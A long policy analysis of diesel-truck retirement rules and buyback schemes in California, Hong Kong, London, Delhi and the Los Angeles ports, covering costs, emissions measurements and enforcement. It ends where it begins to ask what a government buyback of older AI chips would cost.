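CARB responded with Clean Truck Check, which resembles the regular emissions test for cars. It began in January 2023 with roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing trucks. Owners then had to register each truck in a new database and pay $30 a year. Later, they also had to have each truck tested regularly.

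These dates also slipped. Five days before the registration deadline of 31 December 2023, CARB extended it by a month (Heavy Duty Trucking, *CARB Extends Clean Truck Check Reporting Deadline*, 2023). Regular testing was due to start in 2024 but began on 1 January 2025.

Registration has since improved. In 2024, 62% of the 110,090 trucks screened by CARB's sensors were in the database, according to CARB's *Enforcement Data* page for that year. In 2025, the share was 88% of 277,871 trucks, according to CARB's *Enforcement Data* page for Clean Truck Check. The sensors may have been in different places in the two years, so some of the increase could come from a different mix of traffic.

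Nearly 34,000 of the trucks screened in 2025 were still unregistered. CARB sent 7,183 first warnings and 3,410 formal notices of violation that year, and 1,240 trucks registered after a notice. It denied compliance certificates to 1,681 more, which for Californian trucks means a hold on the registration. Although its sensors can read number plates, CARB has followed up only a minority of the cases it detects.

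On 27 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) rejected the part of California's official plan for meeting federal air standards that applies the programme to trucks from other states and countries. The EPA says California can't enforce the programme against those trucks, but Lockridge (2026), in *California*, reported two days later that CARB had said it would continue to do so.

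### The electric truck rule that never took hold

CARB planned to follow the Truck and Bus Regulation with Advanced Clean Fleets, a much more ambitious rule adopted in 2023. It would have made many fleets replace their combustion trucks with zero-emission ones over time. The rule covered trucks that serve ports, federal fleets, and companies with at least 50 trucks or more than $50 million in yearly revenue, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026). State and local governments had their own requirements.

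To enforce its rule on private and federal fleets, California needed a waiver from the EPA, because federal law restricts the vehicle standards that states can set. CARB applied in November 2023 but withdrew the request on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, because it expected his administration to refuse. It then settled several lawsuits by agreeing not to enforce the parts of the rule covering those fleets and to propose their repeal. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agreement not to enforce them was retroactive to November 2023, when the first requirements were due to take effect.

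According to CARB, the board approved the repeal in September 2025, and it became final on 10 September 2026, when the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it. The repeal did not change the Truck and Bus Regulation's 2010 engine requirement.

CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* says that the repeal has no effect on costs or emissions, since the requirements were never enforceable without the waiver. That is true of what CARB could legally require, but some owners may have acted on the deadlines before the repeal. A company that bought electric trucks early to meet the rule now competes with companies that waited, much as Lawson did in 2014.

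Only the requirements for state and local government fleets remain. Half of the new trucks most of these fleets buy must be zero-emission, and all of them must be from 2030. CARB has allowed more time and wider exemptions here too, and estimates that public fleets will buy 3,159 fewer zero-emission vehicles by 2035 as a result.

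## What did California's truck rules cost, and did the retrofits work?

California never enforced Advanced Clean Fleets against private companies, but the older Truck and Bus Regulation made owners spend a lot on filters and newer trucks. When CARB adopted that regulation in December 2008, it estimated the cost to the trucking industry at $5.5 billion. Miller reported in *CARB Adopts Emission Rules; Truckers Decry Added Costs* that others expected a higher cost.

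CARB lowered its cost estimate to $2.2 billion after the 2010 amendments. CARB's *Costs and Cost Methodology* explains that staff took real fleets from a survey and simulated how each would normally replace its trucks and what it would do to comply. The estimated cost of the rule is the difference in spending between the two. Both estimates are forecasts from before the first deadline, so neither shows what owners actually spent.

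The lower figure also leaves out any fall in the resale value of old trucks. CARB reasoned that the amended rule would force out only trucks at least 20 years old, which had practically no value. That was roughly true until 2020, but by 2023 the rule was banning engines that were only about 14 years old. On the other hand, CARB counted costs for many out-of-state trucks that could have used the low-mileage exemption.

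CARB estimated that the amended rule would cost $1.70 per pound of nitrogen oxides prevented and $44 per pound of soot, slightly less than the original rule's $1.76 and $46. Since the amendments lowered the total cost by about 60%, they must have reduced the expected pollution cuts by nearly as much.

### Who paid

Truck owners paid most of the cost themselves, though some got grants. CARB expected the rule to cost $1.8 billion, excluding maintenance and paperwork. It expected California fleets of three or fewer trucks to pay 53% of that, even though they owned less than a quarter of the vehicles.

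CARB expected the cost to depend heavily on a fleet's age. Among larger fleets of heavy trucks, it expected no extra cost for companies whose trucks averaged three years old or less, because those companies would replace their trucks before any deadline. It expected companies whose trucks averaged more than 20 years old to pay about $20,600 per truck.

CARB also calculated the cost for three real companies from 2010 to 2025, beyond their normal spending on trucks. The last column shows the amended cost divided by the number of trucks.

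| Company | Trucks | Original rule | Amended rule | Amended rule, per truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving company | 14 | $160,000 | $74,000 | $5,300 |
| Concrete company | 18 | $440,000 | $230,000 | $12,800 |
| Freight company | 33 | $410,000 | $185,000 | $5,600 |

CARB estimated the freight company's cost at about 0.3% of its annual revenue. That average makes the rule look easier to afford than it was, because the spending was uneven. The company normally replaced two trucks a year, but it would have to replace 11 ahead of schedule in 2022 and 2023.

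### Filter, newer truck or sale?

An installed filter cost about $15,000 for an engine from 1994 to 2006, according to CARB. The agency expected a used 2008 truck to cost $35,000 in 2013, and an older truck to fetch between $5,000 and $20,000 as a trade-in. Some companies normally bought much more expensive trucks. The moving company, for example, paid about $94,000 for each replacement after trade-in.

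Suppose a driver's only truck has a 2001 engine and is worth $10,000 at the end of 2013. The driver can fit a filter by January 2014 and keep the truck until January 2021 at the latest. The filter costs $15,000 and the driver gives up the $10,000 the truck would sell for, so this option costs $25,000 in total. A used 2008 truck comes with a filter and is legal to drive until January 2023. It costs $35,000, or about $3,900 a year over nine years.

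The table compares the two, leaving out interest, repairs and the newer truck's value at the end. The figures for remaining years of use are invented.

| Years of use left in the old truck | Filter, if the old truck is worth $10,000 | Filter, if the old truck is worth nothing | Used 2008 truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12,500 a year | $7,500 a year | $3,900 a year |
| 4 | $6,300 a year | $3,800 a year | $3,900 a year |
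| 7 | $3,600 a year | $2,100 a year | $3,900 a year |

At a trade-in value of $10,000, the filter is the better choice only if the truck would last more than about six years. If many owners sell at once and old trucks become worthless, the truck needs to last only four years. The driver could also sell the truck in another state and not replace it, which makes sense if a truck would earn less than $3,900 a year after running costs.

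The upfront cost may matter more than the cost per year. The filter costs $15,000 and the newer truck costs $25,000 after trade-in, so a driver who can't borrow the other $10,000 may have to choose the filter even when it is worse value.

Most owners seem to have preferred a newer truck to a retrofit. In 2014, researchers checked trucks on a highway near Oakland. Only 8% had a retrofitted filter, while 64% had one installed at the factory. Many owners of those newer trucks would have bought them even without the rules.

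### Measuring exhaust from passing trucks

Engineers from the University of California, Berkeley, have measured truck exhaust on the uphill approach to the Caldecott Tunnel since before the first deadline. CARB paid for much of the work, but the measurements don't depend on the agency's forecasts. *Plume Capture Measurement of Vehicle Emissions at the Caldecott Tunnel* (Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter, 2024) covers the period up to 2023.

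The engineers parked a van full of instruments on an overpass and drew in air from above the road through a flexible duct. When a truck passed underneath, the instruments recorded a short rise in soot, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide. The size of the rise depends on how much of the plume reaches the duct, so on its own it says little about the truck. But nearly all the carbon in diesel leaves the engine as carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel produced the captured exhaust. A kilogram of diesel contains 870 grams of carbon, so:

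**Grams of pollutant per kilogram of fuel = 870 × (pollutant in the plume ÷ carbon in the plume's carbon dioxide)**

A truck whose plume contains one milligram of soot for every 1,000 milligrams of carbon emits 0.87 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, which was about the average in 2010.

A roadside camera recorded each license plate. The engineers matched the plates to state registration records and to TRUCRS, CARB's compliance database, to find each engine's model year and whether the truck had a retrofitted filter. They left out trucks that passed too close together for them to tell the plumes apart.

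"Soot" here means black carbon, the main component of diesel soot. SCR (selective catalytic reduction) is the system most engines from 2010 onwards use to remove nitrogen oxides. It sprays into the exhaust a fluid that forms ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides.

| Year | Trucks with a filter | Trucks with SCR | Soot (g per kg of fuel) | Nitrogen oxides (g per kg of fuel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
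| 2010 | 15% | 2% | 0.86 | 31.3 |
| 2014 | 72% | 33% | 0.41 | 16.3 |
| 2018 | 91% | 59% | 0.18 | 13.2 |
| 2021 | 99% | 87% | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | over 99% | 98% | 0.07 | 7.8 |

The trucks' soot emissions fell by 92% between 2010 and 2023, and their nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 75%. The instruments measured each truck for only a few seconds on one hill, but they measured about 1,000 trucks in most years, so declines this large are not in doubt.

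It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rule. Federal standards already required new trucks to be cleaner, and old trucks wear out. The median engine at the tunnel was eight years old in both 2010 and 2023. Even without the rule, at least half of the trucks in 2023 would have had engines from 2015 or later if the mix of engine ages had stayed the same.

The rule's effect is easier to see in the early years. Between 2010 and 2014, the median engine became six model years newer, though some companies were also making purchases they had put off during the recession.

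The tunnel data also help to check CARB's compliance rates. CARB's *Senate Bill 1 Report* (2025) says that 99% of California-registered trucks and 95% of out-of-state trucks complied in 2022. At the tunnel in 2023, only 23 of 1,027 trucks had engines from before 2010. Because this was a count of trucks on the road, not a rate based on registrations, it suggests that compliance was high, at least on that highway.

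### How well the retrofits worked

*Measuring Real-World Emissions from the On-Road Heavy-Duty Truck Fleet* (Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter, 2019) compared retrofitted trucks with others at the tunnel. The table combines its results with those of the later study, all in grams of soot per kilogram of fuel.

| Truck | 2014–2018 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 engine, no filter | 0.72 | Too few trucks |
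| 1994–2006 engine, retrofitted filter | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 2007–2009 engine, factory filter | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 2010 or newer engine, factory filter and usually SCR | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The retrofits worked well at first. Trucks that had them emitted 83% less soot than trucks with 2004–2006 engines and no filter, and they also emitted less than trucks with the first generation of factory filters. But only 12% of trucks had retrofits in 2018, so retrofits account for a modest share of the fall in soot since 2010, roughly 10–20% if each of those trucks would otherwise have emitted as much as an unfiltered one.

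The very poor later figure for retrofits comes from only 36 trucks, and its margin of error is larger than the average itself. These trucks were also unusual, since nearly all of them had reached or would soon reach the date when they needed a 2010 engine. An owner who must soon give up a truck has little reason to pay for work on its filter.

The decline of the 2007–2009 factory filters is better established. The later average, based on 197 trucks, is nearly three times the earlier one. Preble and colleagues suggest that the design of the engines is part of the cause. Manufacturers had to limit nitrogen oxides without SCR, so they tuned the engines in a way that produced more soot. The filters clogged faster and had to burn off the soot more often and at higher temperatures. Engines with SCR can produce less soot, which reduces wear on the filter.

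Truck owners at the Port of Oakland also had little time to use the filters they had bought. A separate rule for port trucks banned the oldest ones and required filters on the rest by January 2013. A year later, a second phase made owners replace trucks they had recently fitted with filters. Preble (2017), in *Effects of Advanced After-Treatment Control Technologies on Heavy-Duty Diesel Truck Emissions*, found that the port's trucks emitted 73% less soot and 70% less nitrogen oxides in 2015 than in 2009. She recommends that future programmes replace engines instead of retrofitting them.

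### Why a few trucks produce most of the soot

When nearly every filter works, the few trucks with failed filters produce most of the remaining soot. Suppose 95 trucks have working filters and emit 0.02 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, while five have failed filters and emit 1 gram per kilogram. If all 100 burn the same amount of fuel, the five produce 72% of the soot. If the other 95 had no filters and emitted 0.7 grams per kilogram, the same five would produce only 7%.

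A small share of the trucks produced most of the soot. At the port in 2015, when practically every truck had a filter, 7% of the trucks produced 65% of the soot (Preble, Cados and colleagues, 2018, *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks*). At the tunnel, the dirtiest 10% of trucks produced 73% of the soot in 2018 and 83% in 2023. More than half of the 2018 soot came from the 9% of trucks that still had no filter, either because they were exempt or because their owners were breaking the rule, so failed filters were not the only cause that year.

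Preble and colleagues calculate that repairing the 10% of trucks that emitted the most soot to meet the legal standard for new engines would have cut the 2023 fleet's average soot emissions by another 81%. Doing the same for the worst 10% for nitrogen oxides would have cut average emissions of those gases by 68%. However, the trucks that emit the most soot usually aren't the ones that emit the most nitrogen oxides, so an inspection that tests only for soot would miss many of the worst nitrogen oxide emitters.

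### Nitrogen dioxide and other side effects

A filter has to burn off the soot it traps or it will clog. Many filters do this with a catalyst that turns nitric oxide in the exhaust into nitrogen dioxide, which can burn soot at ordinary exhaust temperatures. Some of the nitrogen dioxide, which harms the lungs, comes out of the tailpipe.

At the tunnel, trucks with retrofitted filters emitted about two and a half times as much nitrogen dioxide as trucks without filters. At the port, Preble found increases of up to six times. The port trucks' average nitrogen dioxide emissions doubled during the first phase of the port rule, while their soot emissions fell.

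SCR solved most of this problem. At the tunnel, newer engines emitted slightly less nitrogen dioxide than the old unfiltered ones, and the fleet's average was 37% lower in 2023 than in 2010. SCR does add some ammonia and nitrous oxide, the latter a greenhouse gas. Preble and colleagues estimate that the cut in soot and the fuel saved by SCR more than offset the warming from nitrous oxide.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems are also wearing out. Average nitrogen oxide emissions from 2010 and newer engines were stable for several years, then rose by about 75% in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, engines from 2010–2012 emitted 5.6 times as much as those from 2016 onwards, yet the Truck and Bus Regulation accepts both. A rule based on model year is cheap to enforce, but it doesn't separate higher-emitting engines from lower-emitting ones of the same year.

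### Verification and recalls

Owners who retrofitted had to use a filter that CARB had verified. CARB tested manufacturers' claims and publishes a list of the devices that passed. Verification didn't prevent failures in use. Cleaire, a maker of retrofit filters, recalled a model after fires. Another filter company, ESW Technologies, bought Cleaire.

Truckers complained that filters broke down. Cackette and Shao blame poor maintenance, which can let ash build up until the filter fails. But the tunnel researchers also list the filter's material and the engine's durability as possible causes, and owners have little control over those.

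Factory-installed equipment also failed. In August 2018 the engine maker Cummins began recalling SCR catalysts in engines from 2010 to 2015, affecting more than 500,000 vehicles nationwide. Californian owners had bought many of these engines to comply with the state's truck rules.

### Where the old trucks went

Trucks that California bans can still be legal in other states, such as Nevada. Western Livestock Journal's *CA rule banning older trucks is a challenge for agriculture* quotes Katie Little of the California Farm Bureau, who said the market was saturated with old trucks that owners had to sell across state lines. She said the trucks had "no resale value", while a 2010 or newer replacement cost from $50,000 to around $200,000. The Farm Bureau represents farmers who opposed the cost, but one would expect prices to fall when thousands of owners must sell at once.

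Nobody seems to have counted the trucks that left California. Before the final deadline, CARB estimated that it would affect about 36,900 trucks registered in California and up to 192,400 registered elsewhere, according to Land Line's *Truck engines older than model year 2010 banned in California*. The 36,900 figure is roughly the most California trucks that deadline could have pushed out of the state. Earlier deadlines would have pushed out more.

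CARB expected most out-of-state companies to comply by sending their newer trucks to California and using their older ones elsewhere, so its plan allowed for leakage.

Used trucks also come into California. Jacobsen and Sallee (2024), in *Achieving a Zero Emission Truck Fleet*, a report for CARB, note that many of the state's trucks come from other states. If a Californian sells a 2005 truck in Nevada and buys a 2012 truck there, California's fleet improves and Nevada's gets worse. The swap can still save lives, because soot does more harm in a crowded city than on an empty highway, but measurements taken only in California will overstate the national benefit.

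Even trucks that owners handed over for destruction may have survived. Overdrive's *CARB dismantled my truck, now it's hauling around Mexico* describes an owner who gave up a 1996 Kenworth in exchange for a grant towards a newer truck. The old truck was supposed to go to a CARB-approved dismantler. This is one anonymous owner's account, so it shows that leakage was possible but not that it was common.

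### Were the health benefits worth the cost?

When CARB amended its diesel rules in 2010, its chair, Mary Nichols, said they would prevent 3,900 premature deaths over 12 years, according to Automotive Fleet's *CARB Amends Diesel Engine Rules*. That figure covers construction equipment as well as trucks and buses, so we can't compare it directly with the truck rule's $2.2 billion cost.

If we value each avoided death at $5 million (an assumption for this example), the truck rule would need to prevent about 450 deaths to cover CARB's lower cost estimate and 1,100 to cover the higher one. Suppose half of the 3,900 avoided deaths that CARB estimated came from the truck rule. Even if CARB overestimated that number by a factor of four, the benefits would still about match the lower cost.

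This comparison makes the rule look worthwhile, but both sides of it come from CARB, the agency that wrote the rule. Heavy Duty Trucking's *CARB to Look at More Flexible Truck & Bus Rule* (2009) reported that CARB was rewriting a research report that critics had challenged.

There is much less independent evidence on health than on exhaust. *PM2.5 exposure disparities persist despite strict vehicle emissions controls in California* reports that fine-particle and nitrogen oxide emissions from the state's road vehicles fell by about 70% between 2000 and 2019, even though traffic grew by about 24%. But this decline is the combined result of rules for cars and trucks. The figures also come from regulators' emissions data, though other measurements show a decline too. No independent study seems to have isolated the truck rule's effect on health and compared it with what owners paid.

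Even if the rule was worth its cost, another policy might have achieved the same for less. Jacobsen and Sallee modelled ways to move 16% of the diesel driving by fleets not covered by the Advanced Clean Fleets rule to zero-emission trucks by 2030. In their model, a mandate cost about six times as much as a system of fees and subsidies, because the mandate fell on owners with average costs, while under fees and subsidies the owners who can switch most cheaply go first.

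The factor of six doesn't apply directly to the Truck and Bus Regulation because it comes from a model of electric trucks. Those trucks suit some jobs far better than others, whereas a filter costs about the same for most owners. But both cases share a basic problem, which is that a deadline based on engine age is the same for a truck that drives through Los Angeles every day as for one that spends most of its time on a quiet rural road, although the first does far more harm.

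## Does paying owners make a deadline work better?

California left most truck owners to pay for compliance themselves, but other governments have set a deadline and paid owners to meet it. Hong Kong is the most informative case because its government first tried paying owners without setting a deadline.

### Hong Kong before and after the ban

In 2007, Hong Kong offered money to owners who replaced their oldest diesel trucks, vans and buses. Owners of about 30% of the eligible vehicles accepted. A second offer, made in 2010, covered somewhat newer vehicles. By March 2013, three months before it closed, owners of only 18% of those vehicles had accepted. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Retirement of Pre-Euro IV Diesel Commercial Vehicles* (2013), officials called this response "lukewarm" and proposed larger payments combined with a ban.

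The new scheme covered every diesel commercial vehicle older than the Euro IV exhaust standard, nearly two thirds of the fleet. The table uses figures from the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Air Pollution Control (Air Pollutant Emission) (Controlled Vehicles) Regulation* (2013).

| Exhaust standard | Vehicles, March 2013 | Age in 2013 (years) | Particle emissions (Euro IV = 1) | Banned from 1 January |
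|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Euro | 19,112 | Over 18 | 34 | 2016 |
| Euro I | 13,196 | 15–18 | 18 | 2017 |
| Euro II | 21,323 | 12–15 | 7.5 | 2018 |
| Euro III | 30,970 | 7–12 | 5 | 2020 |

Owners who scrapped a vehicle before its deadline received 27–33% of the average pre-tax value of a new one in the same class. In the 2013 proposal, this came to about HK$70,000–86,000 ($9,000–11,000) for a typical van and HK$243,000–298,000 ($31,000–38,000) for the heaviest trucks. Owners of younger vehicles received higher rates, which made the offer less prone to adverse selection than a flat payment. The rate fell when a vehicle turned 13 and again at 16, so some owners lost money by waiting.

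The first draft of the plan offered much less to owners who didn't buy a replacement. Transport firms objected that vehicle sellers could then raise their prices, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief*, and the government dropped the distinction. It also moved three of the four deadlines back a year to give scrapyards and the firms that build truck bodies more time.

After the deadline, the transport commissioner could refuse to license the vehicle the next time its owner applied, much as California blocks registrations. The payment offer closed the day before the deadline, and a vehicle qualified only if it had a valid licence when it was scrapped. An owner who missed the deadline therefore lost the payment and, once refused a licence, the right to use the vehicle.

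Hong Kong legislators approved HK$11.4 billion to pay owners to retire some 82,000 vehicles, or about HK$139,000 ($18,000) per vehicle, according to the Environmental Protection Department's *EPD to launch ex-gratia payment scheme in March* (2014). Transit Jam (2019) reported that 97% were off the road by December 2019, when the government postponed the final deadline because of the economy. Owners had retired about 79,000 vehicles when the scheme closed in June 2020, according to *The Environment*, a chapter of the city's official yearbook.

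Many of those vehicles would have gone without the scheme. Their number had fallen by roughly 5% in the year before it began, and at that rate about 23,000 would have gone by June 2020. This leaves about 56,000 additional removals, at around HK$200,000 ($26,000) each. The true cost per additional removal may well be higher, because vehicles wear out faster as they age, so more than 23,000 might have gone anyway.

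The 5% may also be too low because the plan discouraged replacement. Vehicle sellers complained in 2013 that many owners were putting off purchases until they knew what the government would offer. However, the 2010 subsidy was still running for part of that year, which would have raised the figure. If a government announces a payment long before owners can claim it, they may keep their old vehicles on the road while they wait.

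Hong Kong has since repeated the approach with about 40,000 Euro IV vehicles. The Hong Kong government's *Improve Air Quality* puts the cost at HK$7.1 billion, or about HK$178,000 per vehicle. In September 2025 officials extended the deadline for this scheme too, giving owners of vehicles first registered in 2010 and 2011 another year to apply, according to the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *EPD announces extension of application period for Ex-gratia Payment Scheme*.

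### Why a grant is worth less as the deadline approaches

California's Carl Moyer Program has given grants for cleaner engines since 1998. Its central rule is that emission cuts must be "surplus", which the California Air Resources Board defines as earlier than regulation requires, or beyond it. The rule is designed to avoid paying for what the law already requires. Under the current guidelines, approved by the California Air Resources Board (2024), a grant covers only the extra cost of equipment that is cleaner than the law requires.

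The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an old truck does $6,000 of harm a year and would last another eight years, and the state offers $20,000 to replace it. (All three figures are invented.) If a ban is coming, the grant removes only the use that would have taken place before the ban:

**Most a grant is worth = harm per year × the shorter of remaining life and time to the deadline**

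| Time until the ban | Years of use removed | Most a grant is worth | Cost per year removed with a $20,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 8 | $48,000 | $2,500 |
| 5 years | 5 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 years | 3 | $18,000 | $6,700 |
| 1 year | 1 | $6,000 | $20,000 |

The $20,000 grant is good value if it is paid five years before the ban, but poor value if it is paid three years before. A grant paid on the day of the ban removes nothing that the ban wouldn't remove anyway.

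California applies this reasoning through the "project life", the number of years for which a reduction can be credited to a grant. For off-road equipment, the Butte County Air Quality Management District allows up to five years for most replacements and seven for a new engine, but a coming regulation can shorten that. The usual minimum is three years, so an owner who applies two years before a deadline normally gets nothing. The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District says these minimums keep the programme from paying for compliance with deadlines.

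The surplus rule excludes only one source of windfall payments, though. An owner who already planned to buy a cleaner truck early for business reasons can still meet the rule. Over 25 years the programme has granted more than $1.5 billion and replaced over 69,000 engines, or about $22,000 per engine, but these totals don't show how many owners would have replaced their engines anyway.

The calculation also assumes that owners obey the ban. Where many don't, as in California's early years, a late grant can still prevent years of use by an owner who would have kept driving illegally. But such grants would reward owners for breaking the law, and others would learn to wait for a grant.

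Hong Kong, by contrast, paid owners until the day before each ban. By California's test, a payment in late December 2015 for a truck that would lose its right to a licence in January achieved almost nothing beyond the ban itself, so it was compensation. Hong Kong's officials said the payments were meant to relieve financial hardship, and legislators worried especially about drivers who owned a single vehicle. California's rule saves public money but is hard on such drivers, because an owner who can't borrow is likely to put off replacement until grants are no longer available.

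### Gates and fees at the Los Angeles ports

According to the Federal Highway Administration, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach banned old trucks from their terminals in three stages. In October 2008 they banned trucks built before 1989. In January 2010 they banned trucks built in 1989–1993 and required filters on those built in 1994–2003. From January 2012 every truck had to meet the 2007 federal exhaust standard.

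The ports could enforce this unusually easily because every truck had to pass through a gate. Trucks needed a radio tag and an entry in a registry, which in Los Angeles cost $250 plus $100 a year. The first stage barred about 2,000 trucks at once, and Government Fleet's *Los Angeles and Long Beach Ports Inaugurate New Anti-Smog Plan* (2008) reported few delays.

From February 2009 the ports also charged $70 for each haul by a truck below the 2007 standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cleanup at ports starts to pay off*. The charge would total $35,000 a year for a truck making two hauls a day on 250 days (a schedule invented for illustration), so an old truck could become uneconomic long before its ban. The ports also subsidised some replacements.

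The fleet changed quickly. Douglas Lawson of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and colleagues at the University of Denver found that the average age of trucks at a Port of Los Angeles site fell from 12.7 years in April 2008 to 2.5 years in May 2010. On the highway near Oakland, the median truck engine was still eight years old in 2010. By the final stage of the ban, only 1,473 of 11,772 trucks were due to lose access, according to the Port of Los Angeles' *100 Percent of Containers In and Out of Port Terminals Now Hauled*. The ports say they cut truck pollution by more than 90% in a little over three years (Clean Air Action Plan's *Trucks*).

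These figures cover only trucks serving the ports. A heavy truck with a 1995 engine and no filter lost access to the terminals in 2010, but the statewide rule let it run on other routes until 2016. Some of the improvement at the ports therefore probably came from old trucks moving to other routes in California.

The fast schedule was hard on drivers who owned their trucks. In early 2009 a truck that met the 2007 standard was about two years old at most, so there were no cheap used ones to buy. Fitting a filter to a truck from the late 1990s let it keep working at the port only until 2012. CARB later gave the price of a filter as $15,000, which works out to $7,500 for each year of port work.

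The Port of Los Angeles proposed to solve this by requiring trucking companies to employ their drivers and so take on the cost of the trucks. The port reasoned that independent drivers were too poor to afford cleaner trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. *Clean Truck Program*, a student thesis from Occidental College, says that Long Beach let companies keep using contractors. The trucking industry fought the Los Angeles requirement as anti-competitive, and the ports met their early targets without it.

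That success doesn't show who paid. A contractor who can't get a loan may have to lease a truck, possibly from the company that hires him. He then owes the same amount each month however little work he gets. A subsidy to whoever buys the truck helps the contractor only if the buyer charges him less for the lease.

### A daily charge in London

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone lets owners keep driving old vehicles in the zone for £12.50 a day. That comes to £3,125 a year for someone who drives there on 250 days, and £150 for someone who drives there once a month. The charge therefore puts the most pressure on the vehicles that people use most, which a deadline based on age cannot do.

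When the zone expanded to outer London in 2023, the mayor offered grants to residents, small businesses and charities with vehicles that would incur the charge. Once approved, applicants had one to six months to prove that they had scrapped, donated or retrofitted the vehicle (TfL (2024)). The scheme removed 35,094 cars and 17,964 vans, and its budget grew from £110 million to £210 million, according to Air Quality News' *ULEZ scrappage scheme*. The final budget works out to about £4,000 per vehicle.

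London's grants were an expensive way to reduce pollution. They cut nitrogen oxides by an estimated 160 tonnes a year. If the vehicles would have run for another five years (an invented figure), the grants cost about £260,000 per tonne, compared with the roughly $3,400 per ton that CARB forecast for its truck rule. The comparison is unfair to London because it ignores other pollutants and because vans and cars emit far less than heavy trucks. Still, the gap is so large that the grants make more sense as help for people facing a new charge than as a way to reduce pollution.

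Many of the payments probably went to owners who would have replaced their vehicles anyway, since someone who drove daily faced more than £3,000 a year in charges and had good reason to replace the car without a grant. More than 96% of vehicles in the zone met its standards by the time TfL announced that the scheme would close, but most of them never needed a grant. Some of the removed vehicles are still running. The Mayor of London reports that owners donated more than 680 to Ukraine, a form of leakage that the scheme deliberately allowed.

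### Delhi's age limits

Delhi set strict age limits on vehicles and offered owners very little for scrapping them. In 2014 and 2015 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, barred diesel vehicles more than 10 years old and petrol vehicles more than 15 years old from Delhi and the surrounding region. The Supreme Court upheld the limits in 2018. Construction World's *Vehicle Scrappage Scheme Gains Traction* reports that Indian states take up to 25% off vehicle tax for people who scrap an old private vehicle, and that manufacturers take 1.5–3% off the price of a new one.

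On 1 July 2025, fuel stations in Delhi began refusing to serve over-age vehicles, which cameras identified by their number plates. The used-car site VahanBazaar's *Age Not Emissions* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. Within days the Delhi government asked for a pause, citing problems with the cameras and the data, and on 8 July the region's air quality commission suspended the fuel ban. In August the Supreme Court barred officials from taking coercive action against owners because of a vehicle's age. The Wire (2025) described this as effectively stalling the 2018 ban.

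The court narrowed that protection on 17 December 2025 to vehicles that meet BS-IV, an Indian exhaust standard introduced in 2010, or a later standard. Delhi's government had asked for the change so that it could act against dirtier vehicles (Verdictum). Police had seized more than 17,000 over-age vehicles in the city by 2 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 17,000 end of life vehicles seized in Delhi till Nov 2* (2026).

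The rules for newer vehicles conflict. Police can't seize a BS-IV car for its age alone, but Delhi's fuel stations now refuse any vehicle without a valid pollution certificate, and the software at testing centres won't issue one to a car past its age limit. The owner of a 2016 car asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to resolve this, and VahanBazaar reported in early November that the case was still pending. The court has also told Delhi and three neighbouring states to explain how they keep over-age vehicles off the roads (Hindustan Times' *SC seeks answers from Delhi, three states on vehicle pollution control measures* (2026)).

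Eight years after the Supreme Court upheld the age limits, owners had scrapped only 7% of the over-age vehicles identified in the region. The air quality commission told the court in November 2026 that it had identified 2.54 million such vehicles, of which 185,000 had been scrapped and about 2.36 million were still in use, according to Amar Ujala's *सुप्रीम कोर्ट* (2026).

In June 2026 the Indian government added money for the heaviest polluters, approving 95.85 billion rupees to replace about 207,000 trucks and buses within two years, partly through cheaper loans (Centre for Science and Environment's *CSE welcomes direct fleet renewal and electric vehicle integration in Delhi-NCR* (2026)). That is about 463,000 rupees, or roughly $5,000, per vehicle. Owners must scrap vehicles that predate the BS-IV emission standard but may sell BS-IV ones into certain cities outside Delhi-NCR, according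 to the Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs (2026). Officials aimed for 25,000 registrations by the end of October (Hindustan Times' *1 year target set for vehicle replacement scheme in Delhi, Haryana, UP* (2026)).

### Payment or enforcement?

The costs in the table are budgets or grants divided by vehicles, so they include windfalls.

| Programme | Pressure on owners | Public cost per vehicle | Share removed |
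|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2007 offer | None | Not comparable | About 30% |
| Hong Kong, 2010 offer | None | Not comparable | 18% |
| Hong Kong, 2014–2020 | Refusal of licence | $18,000 | 96% |
| Los Angeles and Long Beach ports | Ban at the gate, $70 per haul | Mixed with private spending | Nearly all, from port work only |
| London grants | £12.50 a day | £4,000 (about $5,000) | Unknown |
| Delhi region, before the 2026 scheme | Ban, often suspended | Very little | 7% |

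Hong Kong's results suggest that payments work far better with a deadline, but they are weaker evidence that paying owners makes a deadline work better. California blocked registration of trucks that didn't comply, and nearly all trucks registered in the state complied by 2022, mostly at their owners' expense. Delhi may have failed because it didn't compensate owners, but its officials also had unreliable data, faulty cameras and, for months, a court order against enforcement.

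Payments may still help a government keep to its deadlines. Hong Kong's last deadline slipped by about six months, while California delayed some of its deadlines by years and Delhi's fuel ban lasted about a week. But Hong Kong is a single city with about 82,000 vehicles to remove, while Delhi's region has more than two million, many of them probably scooters and motorcycles owned by households.

None of these governments randomly varied the payment or the deadline, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Hong Kong simultaneously raised its payments, dropped the requirement to buy a replacement, and introduced the ban. The ports combined bans, fees and subsidies during a recession.

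Researchers could use Hong Kong's records to answer part of the question. A vehicle first registered in March 1995 had to be retired a year earlier than one registered that April, though their owners were offered about the same money. Comparing when owners scrapped vehicles from each month would isolate the effect of the deadline. The payment also dropped when a vehicle turned thirteen, by about HK$8,000 for a typical van, and studying that drop would help show how much the money mattered.

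## What would a buyback of older AI chips cost, and what would it remove?

Hong Kong set aside about $18,000 for each truck, van or bus it wanted to retire. An H100 usually sells for more than that. No government seems to have bought back AI chips or published an estimate of the cost, so any estimate has to start with what a chip is worth to its owner.

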